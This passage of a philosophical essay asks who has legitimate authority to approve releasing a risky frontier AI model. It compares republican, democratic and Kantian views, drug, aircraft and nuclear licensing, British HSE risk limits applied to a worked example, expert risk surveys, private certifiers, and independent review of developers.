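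*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) extends the idea to risk. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing there and threw rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his father's wife said. The boy was unhurt, so accounts based only on harm give little reason to object. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the family's real complaint was about power. The company could expose them to danger without having to justify itself or face a serious penalty, and the family could avoid the cars only by staying off the streets around their home.

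Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish a robotaxi's passengers from the pedestrians around it. A passenger depends on the developer, but the developer does not dominate her, because she chose the ride and the developer is accountable to her. A pedestrian can do nothing to keep the car off her street except campaign for a ban, and only traffic law limits what the developer may decide about the risk she faces. An AI company's customers are in the same position as the passenger, while a hospital patient whose records a criminal attacks using the company's model is in the same position as the pedestrian.

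The executives in the example release have this kind of power over 8 billion people. They have it even if they decide not to release the model, just as the kind master has power over the slave he leaves alone. Republicans therefore object to the company's standing ability to release what it likes, even when it makes a cautious decision.

But domination comes in degrees, as Maheshwari and Nyholm accept, and imposing a 1 in 80 billion chance of death on someone gives the company very little power over them. Lazar points out that when a few people hold power over many, modest effects on each individual can add up to a great deal of power. So the republican objection is more serious for a company that can keep releasing models, and most serious for one whose model might kill everyone.

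Critics say the account rules out too much, since anyone who throws a frisbee in a park or drives a car puts strangers at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that the benefits often outweigh the domination in everyday cases. But they also say in the same paper that a dominating risk is probably impermissible whatever its benefits. If benefits can excuse driving, an AI company may argue that they excuse releasing its model too. A better reply, as with Hansson's test, is that no driver can set the rules alone, whereas an AI developer writes many of them and faces no comparable risk from most of the people it endangers.

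Lazar rejects the republican idea of freedom. He thinks removing every possibility of interference is neither achievable nor desirable, and that people should worry instead about how likely wrongful interference is. On his account, a careful developer threatens freedom less than a reckless one. A republican can agree that the careful developer is safer but would add that the public has no assurance it will stay careful.

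Government approval does not necessarily end domination. Arizona permitted the tests, and companies had moved them there to avoid stricter rules in states such as California. Maheshwari and Nyholm criticise the officials who approved the tests as well as the companies, because neither gave residents a say. They want people at risk to have some part in the decision and a way to challenge it. Compensation alone would leave the companies with the same power over them.

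### Equals who disagree

Suppose one person would accept the example release only if the chance of an accident were below 1 in a million. A patient waiting for a new drug would accept 1 in 1,000, and the executives accept 1 in 10,000. They differ over how much danger the benefits are worth, and none of them has made a factual mistake. The executives' view prevails only because they run the company.

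Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that equal votes are the fair response to this kind of disagreement, because everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests. If one group's judgement settles matters that affect everybody, the others can see that their interests and opinions count for less. Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), puts more weight on avoiding hierarchy. He thinks people have a claim not to be other people's inferiors, and that an equal opportunity to influence a decision protects this claim even for those who lose and still bear the risk.

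Christiano's argument for voting covers only matters in which people's lives are closely connected and their stakes are roughly equal, not everything they disagree about. The danger in the example release fits this description well, because it falls evenly on everyone. The benefits fit less well, since the patient may gain a great deal and someone who never uses the model may gain nothing. The argument also seems to require a vote of the whole world, which no legislature represents.

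### Where the three arguments part

The views disagree about bodies that are public but undemocratic. A king might set up a strict AI regulator with clear published rules and let citizens sue any company that breaks them. A democratic theorist would object because the citizens had no equal say in the rules. Kant thought people owe obedience even to imperfect states, so he might accept the king's regulator, but Cordelli would not. In a reply to her critics, she argues that a people cannot validly authorise an autocrat to rule them, because "rightful honour", Kant's duty not to let others use you as a mere means, limits what they can give up.

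Republican theorists could disagree about the king's regulator. Douglas and colleagues cite Frank Lovett's definition, on which power is arbitrary to the extent that effective and commonly known rules do not constrain it. The regulator does well on this definition, at least in its control of the companies. Pettit asks whether the people subject to a power control it, and the king's subjects do not, because he could repeal the rules at any time.

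The objections also differ in how much they depend on the size of the risk. Kantians and democratic theorists object to the executives deciding alone even if each person's risk is 1 in 80 billion, as long as people reasonably disagree about whether to accept it. The republican objection is weaker when the company has less power over each person.

Kantians, republicans and democratic theorists would all let a developer keep some discretion. Kantians could accept this if the law had already settled how much risk is allowed and the developer only applied it. Republicans would want effective limits and a way to challenge the developer. Democratic theorists would want citizens to have chosen the arrangement as equals and to be able to change it.

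### Whether releasing a model is governing

A company can reply that it is only selling a product. Kitchen knife sellers also expose others to danger, and nobody thinks they need a public mandate. Lazar's account of power helps to test this reply. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or beliefs without their being able to do the same to you. Governing means settling, carrying out and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Social media companies, for example, govern when they police what people say online.

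By these definitions, a developer that decides which requests its model will refuse governs its users. It does not govern the hospital patient in the same way, because it gives her no rules to follow and only changes her risk of harm. A release is therefore a use of power over strangers, but not clearly an act of government.

The safety framework behind an AI release is closer to a public authority's decision than the release itself is. When a company decides which dangers are tolerable, and no law sets a different level, the company's standard determines how much risk the public bears. A knife seller doesn't set such a standard, because kitchen knives carry familiar risks that lawmakers have long been able to restrict.

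The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI creates new demands for legitimacy, arguing that people use it within systems that are already coercive or that it doesn't make coercion more pervasive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the test should be whether there is a new relation of power, either because someone new holds the power or because the power itself has changed. The firm Northpointe, whose COMPAS software estimates whether defendants will reoffend, gained influence over detention decisions that had belonged to the state. A frontier developer likewise gains power over patients with whom it had no relation before.

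Lazar asks what power is for, how it is used, and who may use it. A model's benefits are relevant only to the first question. On how power is used, he requires limits on its scope, known rules that apply consistently, and a way for those affected to challenge decisions and ultimately replace the people in charge. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules, but they can rewrite them, and the public cannot replace their executives. On who may use power, Lazar assumes that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation.

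He also explains who can complain when somebody uses power well but without authority. The person directly affected may have no complaint, because the decision was good for her, but everyone else still has one, because they share the right to determine who holds power among them. A release could therefore be justifiable to each person at risk, as contractualists require, and still wrong the public as a whole.

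### Publishing the rules and having authority

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) makes a similar charge against Anthropic. In January 2026 the company published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Abiri, a legal scholar, praises the document's seriousness and openness, but argues that publishing it does not make the company accountable to the people it affects. He says AI has a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to determine the principles governing its behaviour.

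His criticism concerns the character of the models, but the distinction between transparency and authorisation also applies to the decision to release them. Anthropic can explain in a Risk Report why it thinks a model's benefits justify its dangers, but the report's readers have not given it permission to release the model.

Abiri cites a 2023 experiment as evidence that the public could take part. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. The resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment.

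The experiment shows that ordinary people can contribute workable principles. It is weaker evidence about authority, because Anthropic chose the participants and remained free to ignore them. Participants also considered how a model should behave, not whether to release it, and a model that behaves as the public wishes may still be too dangerous.

In an earlier article, *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) made a stronger proposal, that citizens draft a constitution through assemblies, hearings and online consultations, and that all frontier models in their jurisdiction be required to train on it. He defined the political community deficit differently in that article, as AI's lack of the social context that makes authority legitimate. The later definition bears more directly on releases, because a public body could fill the gap it describes by making the release decision.

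Public bodies can disagree with one another. Abiri recounts how the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude in February 2026 for "all lawful purposes", and how Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. He concludes that such questions should not depend on the moral fortitude of one chief executive. In this dispute, though, a government department wanted fewer limits. Abiri's argument therefore holds only if a legislature or a treaty settles such questions, rather than whichever official asks.

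### Five versions of the social contract

Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compare AI governance with the standards of five philosophers who based political authority on some kind of agreement or on respect for people's rights. They find that it falls short by all five philosophers' standards, with deficits in accountability, participation, protection of rights, fairness and freedom from coercion. They write mainly about AI in public services such as welfare and policing, but the standards can also be applied to the example release.

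| Philosopher | Source of legitimate authority | What the example release would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Subjects authorise a sovereign who keeps the peace | Permission from an effective sovereign |
| Locke | Consent, and standing laws that protect natural rights | A law that protects lives, and a real chance to opt out |
| Rousseau | Citizens make the laws they live under | Citizens' participation in making the rule |
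| Rawls | People would choose the rules without knowing their own place in society | A rule acceptable to someone who might turn out to be a victim |
| Nozick | Voluntary agreements and respect for rights | Agreement from those whose rights the release would infringe |

The release meets none of these standards as the example describes it, but not all of them support leaving the decision to a public authority. Nozick denied that hypothetical agreement permits anyone to impose something on people, and a majority vote would not satisfy him either. Large modern states struggle to meet Rousseau's standard, so a company is not unusual in failing to meet it.

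Chung and Schiff also treat people's belief that an authority is justified as central, and suggest measuring it with surveys and consultations. Surveys could reveal distrust that a legislature had overlooked, but widespread trust in a developer would not show that it had the right to decide.

### What a legislature permits by saying nothing

Legislatures allow many risks without voting on them. Nobody passed a law authorising people to keep large dogs or sell trampolines, and injuries from both are common. If a legislature can authorise a risk by not forbidding it, a developer may say that its releases are already authorised because no law forbids them. Stone and Mittelstadt's assumption that already legitimate powers need no new justification would then cover those releases.

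However, a legislature may leave a risk unregulated either because it studied the risk and decided to allow it, as it might with trampolines, or because it never considered the risk. The US Congress is aware of AI, and Sam Altman testified before a Senate committee in 2023. But an American bill normally needs the approval of both houses and the president's signature, so it can fail even when a majority of legislators want it. The absence of a law may then be the result of a stalemate, which is poor evidence that the public accepts the risk.

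Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to deal with litter, using a computer that picks them in secret and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some rubbish but cannot show that he has any authority. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any, because authority depends partly on people being able to know about it. A developer that relies on silence as permission likewise cannot show that it has authority.

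The developer could answer that it gives nobody orders and so needs only permission, just as people may walk in a park without a certificate. That is a fair answer, and it explains why a release can be lawful when the law is silent. But it relies on the ordinary freedom to sell things, which does not turn the developer's judgement into the public's. The law's silence is the weakest defence when the danger is new and the developer sets its own limit on risk. A people that left a company free to choose any level of risk for everyone would come uncomfortably close to authorising what Cordelli thinks no people can authorise.

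### A general law or a decision on each release

A legislature could regulate AI models as it regulates cars, by passing general rules and leaving people to follow them. Locke preferred "promulgated standing laws" to decrees made for the occasion, since people can know such laws in advance and officials cannot easily bend them to favour a friend. If a statute forbade any release with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 1,000 people, the example release would carry ten times the permitted risk, and the executives would have no decision to make.

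If a general law sets a limit on risk, someone still has to estimate the risk of each model. Suppose one team of testers estimates it at 1 in 10,000, another at 1 in a million, and the legal limit lies between them. Whoever chooses between the estimates decides whether the model can be released. A speed limit avoids this problem because a police officer can measure speed. When the developer chooses the risk estimate, it keeps most of the power that the law was meant to remove.

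The alternative is prior authorisation, also called licensing, which forbids a release until a named body permits it. This has a clear advantage when nobody can undo a release. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which people must be able to withdraw. A legislature can withdraw its permission for a model on a company's own servers, but not for one whose parameters are already public.

A legislature could not examine every model itself, so it would have to appoint an agency, whose officials would exercise discretion of their own. Douglas and colleagues note that both those who benefit and those at risk depend on a regulator who decides between them. Cordelli thinks that officials can decide legitimately within the right institutions and with the right professional ethos. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of her book, raises the worry that policymaking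 by officials faces legitimacy problems similar to those she finds in privatisation.

The worry is serious if the legislature's only instruction to the agency is to approve models "in the public interest", because an official could impose her own view of acceptable risk, as the executives did. It is less serious if the legislature sets the level of risk, requires written reasons and can overrule the agency or replace its head. The Kantian, republican and democratic arguments therefore support a public decision about how much risk is acceptable. They support separate approval of each release only where a general rule would leave the developer to judge whether it had complied, or where a mistake would be irreversible. Small updates to a model that everyone agrees is safe would not need separate approval.

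### Majorities and unjust risks

A legislature can also use its authority badly. Suppose the whole danger of the example release falls on one town of 10,000 people, perhaps because the model will run the town's chemical plant. Each resident then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in the accident, which is 800,000 times the risk in the original example. The rest of the country gets most of the benefits and votes for the release by a large majority.

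The residents had equal votes, so under simple majority rule they have no complaint. Christiano has a better answer. He thinks a democracy loses its authority when it publicly treats some citizens as less than equals. A Kantian would add that citizens have rights no vote can remove, and a republican would want the town to be able to challenge the decision in court. These are good answers, but they mean that a majority's approval is not enough. They also rely on judges or a constitution to set limits on the majority, and people will disagree about those limits too.

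The company is no better placed to protect the town. If its executives decided alone, the residents would have no vote and often no right to be heard. The possibility that a majority might act unjustly is a reason to limit public authority, but it doesn't entitle the developer to replace that authority.

### A mandate without competence

A legislature may have the voters' authority to decide without knowing much about machine learning. Lazar denies that competence alone confers a right to rule. He says that using power well may give someone a strong claim to hold it, but that the political community must still license them to do so. Maffettone, in *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy, and Market Structure*, gives less weight to democratic procedure. He thinks the legitimacy of state institutions also depends on the results they achieve, though Cordelli, too, takes results into account.

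The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Even if an incompetent legislature keeps its right to decide, it has a strong duty to find advisers who understand the models, because people's lives depend on whether it decides well. Someone who thinks results affect legitimacy can still want the public to choose which results matter most, since knowing how a model works does not settle how many deaths its benefits are worth.

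Incompetence does the most damage when the legislature cannot check what it is told. It might set a sensible risk limit of 1 in 100,000 and appoint an honest agency, but if only the developer's staff can estimate the risk, the agency has to accept their estimate, and the company would still control the decision through the number it reported.

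## The view that an independent expert body should decide

An agency with its own scientists would not have to accept the developer's estimate of the risk. It could test a model itself and forbid the release if the danger was too great. People already rely on specialists to keep dangerous drugs out of pharmacies and unsafe aircraft on the ground, and hardly anyone objects that these specialists are unelected. The five executives in the example understand their model but gain from releasing it. Independent experts could have the knowledge to judge it without that motive, whereas most of the 8 billion people at risk have no stake in the sale but lack the knowledge.

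### Authority as a service

The best-known defence of this idea is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do.

*The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out three conditions for legitimate authority. The "normal justification thesis" requires that you would act better on the reasons that apply to you by following the authority than by judging for yourself. The "independence condition" requires that getting the matter right is more important than deciding it yourself. A matchmaker, for example, might choose your spouse better than you would and still have no authority over whom you marry. The "dependence thesis" requires the authority to try to weigh the reasons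 that already apply to you rather than pursue ends of its own.

If an authority meets these conditions, its orders replace your own judgement of the matter. When a regulator grounds an aircraft because of a cracked wing, the pilot should not weigh the order against his own opinion of the crack and fly if he feels confident. If he obeyed only when he agreed, he would lose the benefit of the regulator's better judgement.

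Raz's theory fits a regulator of AI releases well in one respect. The regulator would give its orders to the developer, whose executives already have strong reasons not to kill strangers. Profit can distort their judgement of whether a release respects those reasons, and the unilateralist's curse makes separate judgements dangerous even when they are honest. If a disinterested body would judge better, the executives would fulfil their own duties more reliably by obeying its refusals.

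The theory is about when people should obey, so it is less helpful about approvals. An approval exposes people to danger through someone else's decision without requiring them to do anything, and the theory doesn't show that anyone may do this to them.

In his 2006 article Raz also held that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they would follow it haphazardly. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest the opposite, and Placani criticises the requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. An AI regulator would find the requirement hard to meet. Airline passengers can't check an engineer's calculations, but they can see that airliners very rarely crash. A new AI regulator would have no such record, and even ten years without an extinction wouldn't by themselves show whether it had been careful or lucky.

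### How licensing works for drugs, aircraft and reactors

The United States has tried two versions of prior authorisation for drugs. The first followed the deaths of more than 100 people in 1937 from elixir of sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. According to Nightingale's *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*, the law Congress passed in response the next year required manufacturers to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) full reports of their safety studies before selling a new drug. They could then sell it without the FDA's explicit approval, unless the agency found within a fixed period that they had not established its safety.

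After thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress in 1962 required manufacturers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for approval. The National Academy of Engineering's *Regulation, Litigation, and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1994) observes that no other American industry had such extensive government oversight of its products.

In all three industries the applicant has to prove its case, but the evidence and the appeals differ.

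| United States | What the applicant must show | Main evidence | How to contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The drug is safe and effective | Laboratory studies and controlled trials on patients | Agency hearing, then a federal appeals court |
| Aircraft | The design meets published safety standards | Engineering analysis, ground tests and test flights | Federal appeals court |
| Nuclear reactors | The plant can operate safely | Analysis of possible accidents | Licensing board and commission, then a federal appeals court |

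The courts generally check whether the agency followed the law and had adequate evidence, and do not repeat the scientific assessment. People who live near a planned reactor can also demand a hearing and argue against the licence. That right would be important for AI, because a developer is likely to appeal against a refusal, but only the people at risk have a reason to appeal against an approval.

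The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose a deadline arrives and the agency's testers still can't tell whether the example model's risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The company could release the model under the 1938 rule but not under the 1962 rule.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes an American review agency for AI closer to the 1938 model. It would review models for 30 days before release, with a 72-hour procedure for emergencies. The government would always bear the burden of proof, no restriction could last without an independently validated finding, and orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. Rasser wrote after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models at short notice. His rules would protect companies against arbitrary officials, but the public would bear any risk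 that the agency failed to establish in time.

A regulator that must give positive approval can also be too cautious. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market, became a national hero. *New Rules for New Drugs* recounts that officials learned from her example that they would be rewarded for caution but not for approving even a very effective drug. The victims of a bad approval are easy to identify, whereas someone who dies for lack of an unapproved drug may never have heard of it. An AI regulator would have the same incentive to refuse approval.

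### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which they are. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he denies that this gives those people authority over everyone else. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

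Estlund made the same argument in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, published by Cato Unbound (2006). He imagines Caplan claiming that economists know best and should therefore have more votes. Estlund replies that the argument lacks a premise connecting expertise to authority. He also thinks that reasonable citizens could doubt whether economists, or college graduates, know best, and that this is enough to make it wrong to expect everyone to accept their rule, even if the economists are right.

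Raz's defenders can say that the normal justification thesis is the missing premise, because it explains when expertise produces authority. But reasonable people reject that thesis too. Peter reports in *Political Authority and Expertise* that the philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz doesn't distinguish clearly enough between expertise and authority. For example, the friend with bad investments might do better by following your advice and still have no duty to obey you.

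*Authority and Expertise* raises the further difficulty that people in a society with many different outlooks may have reason to follow different experts, or none, so no single expert has authority over all of them. For example, a patient who wants new medicines quickly and a parent who fears a catastrophe might each act better on their own reasons by trusting different panels, but an AI regulator would have to make one decision for both.

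Estlund writes in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "What makes you boss?" is a real question that sometimes has a satisfactory answer. For an expert body, "because the legislature appointed us and can replace us" is a better answer than "because we know best", and it makes the body's authority depend on the legislature. Experts can still claim independence in assessing the risk, because a minister who overruled them there would be changing a finding of fact to suit herself. They have a much weaker claim to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

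### Checking a limit and setting it

Certifying that a model's risk is below 1 in 100,000 is a difficult technical task, but choosing that limit instead of 1 in 1,000 means deciding how many deaths to accept in exchange for the model's benefits. Engineers can say what would be lost under a stricter limit and whether anyone could meet it, but they are not trained to judge how much benefit others should give up to save a life.

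Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work and industry. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, divides risks into three regions. Some are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Others are "broadly acceptable" and usually need no further action. Those in between are tolerable if the operator reduces them as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE is unusually open in saying that the boundaries result from deliberation and negotiation and reflect the "value preferences of stakeholders".

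The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its limit for large accidents on a judgement by ministers. Oil and chemical installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, endangered the people who lived around them. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE also accepts that society may reject a risk that experts think is under control, and says it would then consider a ban.

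HSE has similarly held that people should have an accurate account of important industrial risks. It took this position in its document on nuclear power, although it recalled that many experts thought figures on risk were too difficult for ordinary people, or that discussing them would only provoke objections. The 2001 framework is still current, and in June 2025 HSE said that it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

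### The British limits applied to the example

HSE considers an individual's risk of death broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 per year. For members of the public exposed "in the wider interest of society", it considers a risk above 1 in 10,000 per year unacceptable. In the example release, each person's risk is 1 in 80 billion, 80,000 times lower than the 1 in 1,000,000 threshold.

Under a separate criterion for accidents with many victims, a major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. Read literally, this criterion also permits the example release, because its accident would kill 1,000 people but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening.

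It would be odd, though, to allow an accident that kills 1,000 people to be as likely as one that kills 50. One way to extend the limit to *N* deaths is

maximum yearly chance = (1/5,000) × (50/*N*)ᵃ

where *a* measures how much stricter the limit becomes as accidents get larger. If *a* is 1, the expected number of deaths stays constant at 0.01 per year. A larger *a* treats one accident with 1,000 victims as worse than 20 accidents with 50 victims each.

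| Test | Yearly limit | Example release |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 80,000 times below |
| Accident killing 50 or more, as published | 1 in 5,000 | Half the limit |
| Accident killing 1,000, *a* = 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times above |
| Accident killing 1,000, *a* = 2 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 200 times above |

The last two limits are calculated, not set by HSE. But *a* = 1 is a natural choice. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now-withdrawn instructions for inspectors of major hazard sites, drew the same line through the 50-death criterion. The guidance also mentions research that questioned giving extra weight to large accidents, which is a reason to be wary of *a* = 2.

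So whether the example release passes depends on a choice that no test of the model can settle. HSE designed the criterion for sites such as chemical works and warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. An AI model differs even more from a chemical works, because its possible victims live all over the world, and British ministers had no mandate to decide what people elsewhere should tolerate.

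The result also depends on what counts as one activity. HSE assesses together all the chemical units that a company controls on one site. If a company ran three models, each as dangerous as the one in the example, its total risk would be about 3 in 10,000 per year, which would exceed even the published limit.

An operator that meets a limit must still adopt any safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The withdrawn guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that operators should spend up to ten times the benefit. With 0.1 expected deaths per year, the company in the example would have to spend at most £1.65 million per year to remove the risk. That is trivial for a frontier developer, so the limit would constrain it more than this duty would.

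### The missing limits for AI

Other industries have limits that an outsider can check against an estimate of harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Frontier developers' capability thresholds don't allow this kind of check, because nobody can work out from a crossed threshold how many people are likely to die.

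Developers also use different baselines to judge how much risk a model adds. Some compare it with what a human expert could do, and others with their own previous model or a rival's. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release adds little risk compared with the last but the total keeps rising. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to allow for errors in testing, but companies' frameworks often omit one. There is also no agreed way to add up risks as different as cyberattacks and discrimination, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk is enough to reject a whole model.

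*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts on how much harm different AI risks are likely to cause. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. They estimated the harm from 24 kinds of risk over a five-year period, rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or rights.

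The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, both figures fell to 12 per cent, but no risk fell below 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues say that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks.

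Extended at constant expected deaths, the British criterion would limit the chance of an accident that kills a million people to 1 in 100 million per year. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years is about 2 per cent per year, some two million times higher. The experts also counted purely financial catastrophes, and their figures cover a whole kind of risk rather than one company's model. But even if only one in a thousand of those catastrophes killed a million people, the risk would still be about 2,000 times that limit.

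The estimates are much less certain than the gap suggests. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and 79 per cent of the participants came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues also point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. A government that appointed a panel to assess AI would therefore influence the answer by choosing between specialists and forecasters. Peter argues that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise, and experts' wide disagreement about the chance of catastrophe suggests that AI is one of these issues.

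The experts agreed more about responsibility. For nearly all the risks, they held developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies highly or primarily responsible for dealing with them. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but no more than moderately responsible. This supports strong duties for developers, but it doesn't show that they may authorise releases, because someone can have a duty to reduce a danger without a right to decide how much of it others should bear. Saeri and colleagues note that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, which more data would not resolve.

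### Private certifiers and auditors

Governments could leave part of this work to private organisations. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers who obtained it would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would set independence standards for auditors of AI, require them to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 relies on outside auditors to check frontier developers.

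Private certifiers could hire specialists more quickly than a government agency and revise their tests as models change. Any authority they had would come from whoever appointed them. Under SB 813, that would have been the attorney general, an elected official, but applicants would have proposed their own plans for keeping risk at an acceptable level. By approving a plan, the attorney general would in effect have approved its limit on risk, unless the legislature had already set one. Legal protection for certified developers makes this more serious, because victims would lose some means of redress based on a private body's judgement.

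An auditor has a narrower role, which is to check whether a company followed its own safety framework. The auditor has no say in whether the framework is strict enough, so a company with a lax one could pass easily.

Competition among certifiers is also a danger. If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a strict certifier loses business. A developer that needs only one approval can also keep applying until some certifier wrongly approves a harmful model, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse. The state could prevent this by assigning certifiers to developers and making every refusal public.

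Public agencies can also end up serving the industry they regulate, which political scientists call capture. Promises of well-paid jobs can cause it, but it can also happen without corruption, because regulators and developers may have trained in the same laboratories and share the same idea of what is safe. Rasser replies that the present system is already captured, because companies' unverified claims determine what the government does. He would protect his agency with fixed terms for its leaders, secure funding and mandatory written findings. He accepts the criticism that the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, is too exposed to politics, since the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. His safeguards are sensible, but they would do little about assumptions that regulators and developers share.

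Few people outside the AI developers have worked with the most capable models, so an agency would have to compete with those companies for staff. Regulators who lack specialists may let a manufacturer's own employees check its products, which has failed badly in aviation.

Even a well-staffed and honest body would struggle to measure the risk. If an accident has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its probability is below about 3/*n*. To show by experience alone that a model's yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000, an agency would need about 300,000 accident-free years of similar models in use. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by calculating the risk from the failure rates of parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Nobody has such failure rates for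 the parts of an AI model, and one clever attack may defeat several safeguards at once.

Developers increasingly offer safety cases instead. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers devised safety cases for mature technologies, and that such cases can't rule out unknown risks. An expert body could still find errors in a safety case and reject a weak one. But it would often have to report that it couldn't tell whether a model exceeded the limit. Whether the company could release the model would then depend on where the legislature had placed the burden of proof.

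## Whether those who approve must be separate from those who build

If a legislature or an expert agency approved releases, the decision would no longer belong to the company that built the model. Someone who would leave the final decision with the company can still want different people to build the model and approve its release, because nobody should judge their own case and a second judgement catches errors that the first one missed.

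Courts strictly apply the rule against judging your own cause. In 1852 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set aside a ruling that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had made in favour of a canal company, because he owned shares in it. None of the judges thought the shares had influenced him, but they did not think the losing side should have to take that on trust. The five executives in the example release gain from approving it, so the same objection applies to them however fair they are. People can also be biased without a financial interest. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers.

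Appointing a reviewer with nothing to gain from the release would answer this objection, even if she knew little about AI. But she would catch few errors, so she would need to know more about AI to provide a useful second judgement.

### How many errors a second judgement catches

Suppose builders wrongly pass 20 per cent of unsafe models, and an outside reviewer has the same error rate. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the builders', only 4 per cent of unsafe models get past both (0.2 × 0.2).

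Now suppose that half the time she simply repeats the builders' error, perhaps because she relies on the same faulty test. The other half of the time she judges afresh and misses 20 per cent. In general, the share of unsafe models that pass is

*p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*]

where *p* is the builders' miss rate, *q* is the reviewer's miss rate when she judges afresh, and *c* is the share of the builders' errors that she repeats. Here it is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12 per cent, three times as many as before. Greater skill would not help her much. Even if she never made a mistake of her own, 10 per cent of unsafe models would still pass.

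The company's power to overrule her has a similar effect. If she shares none of the builders' errors, but the company goes ahead with half of the releases she objects to, 12 per cent of unsafe models again reach the public.

| Reviewer | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Independent, and can stop a release | 4% |
| Repeats half of the builders' errors, and can stop a release | 12% |
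| Independent, but the company overrules half of her objections | 12% |
| Repeats half of the errors, and the company overrules half of her objections | 16% |

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured real ones for frontier models. But a second reviewer has sometimes found something that the first missed. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found that the company's evidence did not adequately show this. The weakness matters even though METR accepted the conclusion, because the same reasoning could give the wrong answer about a more capable model.

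### What real separation requires

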